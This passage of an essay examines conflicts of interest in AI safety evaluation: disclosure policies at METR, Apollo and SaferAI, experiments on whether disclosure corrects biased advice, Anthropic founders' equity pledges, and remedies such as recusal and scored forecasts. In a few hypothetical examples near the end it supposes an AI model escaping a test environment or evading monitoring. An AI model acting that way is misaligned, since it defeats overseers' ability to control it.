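Most disclosures only name a tie, but METR also named the decisions that the tie had changed. It stood by its conclusions, but readers now know not to assume that METR found nothing when it doesn't criticize a company. One reader replied that METR needs the relationship more than the companies do.

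Confidentiality limits how much METR can disclose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its funding, its relationships with companies and the models it tests. Only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames for it. Companies would probably share less without these rules, but the rules sometimes prevent METR from telling the public about a tie when it matters most.

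Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as accountants do. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. A client that dislikes the findings can't withhold the fee, but it can hire another evaluator next time. METR doesn't have that problem, though a company can respond to an unwelcome report by refusing METR access.

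### The claim about SaferAI

SaferAI rates AI companies on their safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter published in 2026, claims that SaferAI has not published a policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, although its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and, according to the newsletter, observes its board meetings. The newsletter adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on projects that include SaferAI's rating method.

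This claim needs better support than an unsigned newsletter that quotes no reply from SaferAI. The newsletter also describes a pledge by Anthropic's founders as roughly seven times Coefficient's past giving, but by its own figures of $37.8 billion and $336 million, the pledge is more than 110 times as large. SaferAI might also have an unpublished internal policy.

Even if the ties are as described, they don't show that the ratings are biased. Anthropic consistently comes first, which we would expect either if SaferAI favoured it or if Anthropic had the best safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* itself calls the evaluations apparently rigorous, and reports that Anthropic's score has fallen from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Tallinn's interests are also mixed, because he invests in Anthropic and funds work on the dangers of AI. A short statement beside each rating, disclosing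 the funder's investment and the adviser's role in designing the method, would let readers take both into account.

The next table compares the disclosures that people and organisations have actually made.

| Disclosure | Size of the tie | Dates | Decisions it touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy on OpenAI, 2017 | No equity; the rest personal | Not given | Not given |
| Karnofsky on his wife's equity, 2023 | Share pledged, but not the value | Not given | Said his role might be limited |
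| Epoch AI on FrontierMath, 2025 | Number of problems, but not the payment | Given | Access and ownership explained |
| Epoch AI on its funding | Most donations, but no contracts | Given | Projects named |
| METR on its risk report, 2026 | Not financial | Given | Described in detail |

### Official panels, conferences and auditors

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, names its writers and advisers with their affiliations. Its reviewers include companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An affiliation shows where someone works now, but a professor who used to work at OpenAI, still owns shares in it and is married to one of its engineers would be listed only as a professor.

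The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. Article 68 of the Act requires the experts to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must also complete a public declaration of interests, and the EU's AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts. The article doesn't mention equity, past employment or family, so whether these are disclosed depends on the questions in the declaration.

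The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, which is broad enough to cover shares, an old job and a spouse, but the duty to disclose these to the UN doesn't include a duty to publish them. The Assembly also allowed at most two members from any one institution. This prevents a single company or university from dominating the panel, but ten members from ten universities could still rely on the same funder.

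Researchers whose papers are accepted at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, must disclose in the paper who funded the work and any competing financial interests outside it. The large conferences also collect lists of colleagues, co-authors and relatives, but they use these to stop people from reviewing the work of someone close to them, and don't publish them with the papers. The conferences therefore pay more attention to how personal ties could affect a review than to how they could affect the research.

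Reuters reported on 3 December that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will have to check.

The US independence rules for financial auditors would be a useful model for AI auditors. People who audit a public company can't own its shares, and neither can their immediate families. The lead partner has to hand over after five years. Senior members of the team must wait a year before taking a job overseeing the client's accounts, or the firm can't continue as its auditor. AI auditors could face the same temptations. Unless a rule or contract forbids it, someone could judge a company's safety controls while owning its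 shares or hoping to work there.

### Ties that the rules tend to miss

Public disclosure rules rarely cover friendship. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning shares in the companies they cover, or even AI-related funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company and must disclose the marriage when writing about its competitors. But Transformer states that it won't disclose friendships. Coefficient asks its grant investigators about close friends but keeps the answers private.

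There are good reasons for leaving friendships out of disclosures. Nobody can say exactly when a colleague becomes a friend, a complete list in a small field might be longer than the article, and the friends haven't agreed to be named. Still, a reporter may find it much harder to criticise a friend of ten years than a company in which they own $500 of shares.

Shared housing is easier to define because it depends only on whether two people live at the same address. Open Philanthropy disclosed it in 2017, but standard forms don't ask about it. Housemates may split the rent, eat together every night and hear each other's worries about work, so they can influence each other's views on AI at least as much as a paid consultant could. A form could ask about anyone the author has lived with in the past three years without requiring the author to publish the housemates' names.

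The most important omission from these disclosures may be the job someone hopes to get next. Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded safety research, and later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either shaped his earlier work to get the job. But a grant-maker or evaluator who hoped to move to an AI company next year could truthfully report no income, shares or relatives there. American federal officials must stay out of decisions that affect a company once they start negotiating a job with it. This rule is workable, but people often want a job long before they discuss it with anyone.

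Prestige also goes unreported on most disclosure forms. Under the medical editors' guidance, academic rivalry and intellectual beliefs can create conflicts, but academics who have spent ten years warning that AI will kill everyone, or calling that idea absurd, seldom list this as an interest. Readers can often learn of this kind of stake from the speaker's past public statements. Writers could make this easier by stating when they first took their present view and what they have published in its defence.

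Contracts can hide a tie completely. OpenAI's old exit agreements forbade signatories to acknowledge that the agreements existed, and Epoch's contract kept it from naming its sponsor. After the FrontierMath dispute, a commenter suggested that organisations should answer direct questions, such as whether they have an undisclosed funder, with "yes", "no" or "can't reply". An organisation bound to secrecy could give the last answer without naming anyone, if its contract allowed it to.

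## Does disclosure correct the bias, and what else might?

People who learn that an adviser has a conflict of interest usually trust the advice less, but they seldom know how much to discount it. In some experiments they did worse than people who hadn't been told. Other remedies, such as selling shares, reduce the conflict itself, but the strictest can exclude the people who know most about AI.

### Coins in a jar

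In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid students to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as an adviser or an estimator for six rounds. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value in writing to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed.

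Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess and nothing if they were more than $5 out. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they too wanted the estimator to guess accurately. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Half of their estimators were not told this. The rest saw a note in large bold type under the advice, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed. Advisers also recorded their own best estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, which let the researchers measure how much the advice was exaggerated.

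| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Difference between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
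| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested $3.32 more than they believed when their conflict was hidden and $7.10 more when it was disclosed. Cain and colleagues give two possible reasons. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They may also expect the estimator to discount their advice, and exaggerate to make up for it.

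Estimators didn't discount the suggestions enough to compensate. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the difference between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could have been due to chance.

The result is not clear-cut. Students tended to underestimate the money in the jars, and the inflated advice happened to offset this. As a result, the estimators who saw the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, when the true average was $18.16. They still had larger errors because their guesses varied more. The fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

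A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided the first problem by using the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which advisers could judge fairly well. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 higher than they believed, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand went about $52,000 higher. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, but still not enough, and their average earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

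### When disclosure backfires and when it helps

The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on estimators. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined the mechanisms further, and Sunita Sah later repeated the main study of house prices. Advisers in her replication again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no sign that estimators guessed higher, were less accurate or discounted the advice more, but when she combined the replication with the original study, disclosure had cost estimators money.

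Not every experiment has found that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. The advisers in the experiment didn't expect the people they advised to react strongly to disclosure, and didn't think it made deceiving them more acceptable.

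Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought their profession put clients first, and increased it when they thought self-interest was normal. A safety researcher who mentions their shares before giving a risk estimate may therefore become more careful if colleagues expect researchers to put accuracy first.

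Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the more encouraging experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. In one, estimators got feedback showing that their adviser had suggested an impossible value. In another, they could punish bad advice automatically. Real conflicts more often cause bias that the adviser doesn't notice and nobody else can prove. If a company researcher puts the risk at 5 per cent but would have said 10 without owning shares, they may not be lying, and no feedback will expose them if they are.

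Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this on a ferry, where a man offered more than 250 passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. Eight per cent chose the lottery when he gave no advice, 20 per cent when he recommended it, and 42 per cent when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it. Passengers trusted him less after the disclosure, but they didn't want to cost him the bonus or imply that he was biased. In a related experiment, 84 per cent of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52 per cent when they learned of it from someone else.

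Disclosure can create social pressure, which matters in a small field where people meet often. Karnofsky mentions his marriage at the start of meetings, which is honest, but a guest may then find it awkward to disagree with him about Anthropic. An organiser could reduce the pressure by sending everyone the disclosure the day before and collecting their opinions privately afterwards.

### Expert readers and public arguments

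The students had to rely on their advisers because they couldn't examine the jars. A reader of a published argument about AI risk can check its steps, find a rebuttal and reject the conclusion without offending anybody. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) reports online coin-jar experiments in which disclosure could help when advisers knew only a little more than the people they advised, but did harm when the advisers knew much more. On this evidence, disclosure should work better for a public argument about whether AI systems would seek power than for an employee's description of an unreleased model.

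Even expert readers may not use a disclosure, though. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which real peer reviewers judged real manuscripts. The reviewers considered conflicts of interest important and believed they could correct for them, but disclosure had no effect on their quality ratings. On average, they estimated that they would have given a score of 2.67 without the disclosure, almost the same as their actual average of 2.69.

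The reviewers may have been right not to change their scores, since company funding doesn't by itself make an experiment worse. But as with the sponsored drug trials, experiments with sound methods can still give a biased picture if the sponsor chose which ones to run or publish.

AI debates also continue for years, so readers can learn how particular people tend to argue. Cain thinks disclosure is most likely to help experienced people who repeatedly deal with the same kind of conflict of interest and know how much to discount the advice. But reputation alone may not be enough to correct the bias. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, though disclosure rules might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Commentators on AI compete for readers,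 but readers may reward confidence or agreement with their own views more than accuracy.

A disclosure can also mislead people about honest advice. If a researcher with equity correctly says that a risk is 10 per cent, readers who double the figure because of the shares will be wrong. Robertson found that disclosures may hurt people in most cases where the adviser has a conflict but hasn't given biased advice. Readers who automatically halve a campaigner's estimate can make the same mistake.

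### Ways to remove the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure requires less of people than the alternatives below, since they can keep both their job and their stake. It can also reduce conflicts indirectly, because advisers who know they will have to declare a stake may avoid acquiring one.

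| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Formal influence on one decision | Informal influence on colleagues | Loses that person's knowledge |
| Selling shares | Future gains from the share price | Salary, friendships and reputation | Tax, lost gains and sometimes votes |
| Cash pay | New equity | Existing shares and loyalty to the employer | Higher cash costs and harder recruitment |
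| Pledging equity | Some personal gain, if the donor keeps the promise | Control, prestige and charitable hopes | Large personal sacrifice |
| Independent funding | Dependence on an interested donor | The researcher's own beliefs and career | Less money or slower grants |
| Scored forecasts | Some freedom to be wrong without consequence | The original stake | Time, and possible leaks |

Recusal works when a decision affects one organisation and somebody else can make it. A grant-maker with a close friend at a nonprofit can hand that nonprofit's application to a colleague and keep the rest of their work. Recusal works badly when almost everyone with the necessary knowledge has the same stake. If everyone at Anthropic who owns shares withdrew from decisions about releasing models, few senior people would be left to make them.

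Paying new risk evaluators in cash instead of equity would prevent the problem for them. One participant in an online discussion of this idea estimated that mid-level researchers and engineers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees with cash would cost about $600 million a year. If only 50 of them evaluated risks, replacing just those evaluators' equity would cost about $30 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares.

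The greater difficulty is deciding who counts as an evaluator. A company would have to say who performs the tests, who interprets the results and who decides whether to release the model. If executives with billions of dollars in shares make the final decision, paying the testers in cash does not remove the largest conflict of interest. Good researchers might also refuse a testing job if it meant giving up equity that colleagues on other teams still received.

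A similar remedy could address the opposite bias at nonprofits. A funder could promise a year's salary to any safety researcher who concludes that the risk is too small to justify their work. The researcher could then change their mind without immediately losing their income, though they would still lose status among colleagues who worry about the risk.

### What an 80 per cent pledge leaves in place

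Karnofsky had disclosed a stake in Anthropic without giving its value, but the company's filing shows its size. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which at that price would mean giving away about $16 billion and keeping about $4 billion in shares.

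The founders can change their minds and keep any shares they haven't yet given away. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The pledges aren't worthless, though, because breaking such a public promise would damage a founder's reputation.

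The total also depends on Anthropic's success. Sataua (2026), *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, bases its estimate on the company's latest private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price, more than $30 billion above that estimate.

Even a binding pledge might not weaken the selfish motive as much as the figure of 80 per cent suggests. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is in Anthropic and the share price halves. The founder's own money falls from $20 billion to $10 billion without the pledge, or from $4 billion to $2 billion with it. The pledge cuts the loss in dollars by 80 per cent, but the founder still loses half of their own money. If people care mainly about proportional changes in their wealth, the pledge makes little difference. But few people would live differently on $2 billion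 than on $4 billion, so personal spending may not have been a strong motive to begin with.

The pledge also gives a founder an altruistic reason to want a high share price. Suppose a founder believes that charities can save a life for every $5,000. The pledged $16 billion would then save 3.2 million people, and a 10 per cent fall in the share price would mean 320,000 fewer people saved. A founder who would be ashamed to take a risk to buy a larger house might take the same risk to save those people.

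But this motive could also make a founder more careful. There are about 8 billion people, so 320,000 lives are 0.004 per cent of humanity. Someone who valued every life equally should accept that fall in the share price if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.004 percentage points. The selfish employee in the earlier example wanted a reduction of more than 50 points before giving up $5 million in shares. A pledge therefore improves a founder's incentives a great deal if they weigh all lives equally and judge the risk without bias. The founder's judgement of risk is the weak point, because they can easily see what the donations would achieve but can always find reasons to doubt that slowing down would make anyone safer.

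Anthropic's co-founders can give away most of their shares without giving up control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company they own holds a single "Class F" share, which has no financial value but carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything. Each founder can keep a say in its vote after giving away 98 per cent of their own equity. A separate trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

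Voting control gives the founders a reason to want Anthropic to matter, since a majority vote is worth far more at a leading company than at a failed one. It may also make caution easier, because ordinary shareholders can't remove them for delaying a profitable model. We can't tell from the voting rules alone which effect is larger.

Karnofsky said voting rights were one reason for his wife to keep some of her equity. That reason is now weaker, because she could give away nearly all of it and keep her say in the Class F vote. His other reason, that he would still be married to the company's president, is as strong as before.

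A pledge also does not reduce the founders' prestige and may add to it. They will be famous for building Anthropic, and if the company does well they will be among the largest donors in history. Even with no shares left, they would lose much of that reputation if they admitted that the company should never have existed.

An irrevocable gift to independent trustees would be stronger than a pledge. If the trustees sold the shares and bought a broad range of other investments, the charities' money would no longer depend on Anthropic. But the pledge covers more than 1.3 billion shares, and Anthropic sold 980 million in its record offering, so the trustees would probably need years to sell them without depressing the price.

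### Independent money and scored forecasts

Funders who have no stake in AI but care enough to pay for research are hard to find. Governments can fund evaluators without owning shares, as the UK does with its AI Security Institute, but ministers may want their country's companies to succeed or the public to feel safe. A philanthropist who has spent years warning about AI has a reputation to protect, even without a financial stake.

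Taking money from several funders may be more realistic than looking for a perfectly neutral one. A donor who provides 80 per cent of an evaluator's budget could close the organisation by withdrawing after an unwelcome report, whereas one of ten unconnected donors giving equal amounts could remove only a tenth of the budget. However, the evaluator would spend more time raising money, and the donors would have to be independent in practice, which they wouldn't be if they had all made their fortunes from the same company.

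Comparing recorded forecasts with outcomes can show how biased a person is, even if nobody knows why. Suppose a company's staff give an average probability of 10 per cent to each of 40 possible safety failures, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and eight of them happen. If the forecasts were sound and the events independent, eight or more would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. Readers would have good reason to think that the staff underestimate such risks, and could adjust the staff's next forecasts upward. A campaign group that gave each event an average of 30 per cent would have erred by the same amount in the other direction.

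Scoring rules reward honesty only mildly. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance should expect a score of 0.16 if they forecast 20 per cent and 0.17 if they forecast 10 per cent. A penalty that small won't deter a person with millions of dollars at stake, unless readers keep track of the scores and stop listening to people who do badly.

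If companies worry that forecasts about unreleased models would reveal secrets, they could give the forecasts to an outside body and publish them after each model's release. As Goldman's test of a track record implies, predictions of extinction can't be scored. The forecasts about models can therefore reveal a person's bias about nearer events, but they can't prove that the same bias affects the person's risk estimate.

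### Independence against expertise

The strongest reason not to exclude everyone with a stake is that a biased expert can be more accurate than an unbiased novice. Suppose a government wants to know the probability that a new model could evade its monitoring. Insiders underestimate it by 6 percentage points on average, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. Outsiders have no average bias, but their errors have a standard deviation of 12. If b is the shared bias, s the standard deviation and n the number of independent people whose estimates the government averages, the typical error is

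√(b² + s²/n)

If the government asks one person, the typical error is 7.8 points for an insider and 12 for an outsider, so it should ask the insider. If it averages the estimates of ten people, the error is 6.2 points for insiders and 3.8 for outsiders, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that everybody shares. Outsiders are more accurate than an equal number of insiders when each group has at least four people.

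A rule that makes sense for a large panel may therefore be a mistake for a single adviser. The calculation also assumes that outsiders' errors are independent. If all ten learned about AI from the same few writers, they would share a bias too, and adding more outsiders would help much less.

Strict rules can also create a selection effect. A panel that bars anyone with shares in an AI company will exclude most current staff and many former ones. It will still admit people who refused to work for the companies because they thought the danger was too great, and academics who never applied because they thought the talk of danger was silly. Neither group's average estimate is a neutral starting point.

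One compromise is to let people with a stake give evidence but not vote. A company researcher could explain how a model behaved in tests, and a panel whose members hold no shares could ask questions and then decide. The panel would need enough expertise to notice what the researcher had left out. In Robertson's experiments, having an unbiased adviser available improved people's answers more than anything else, and disclosure helped when people could consult one. But they were poor judges of when they needed one, so the panel should always get a second opinion, even when the first adviser seems trustworthy.
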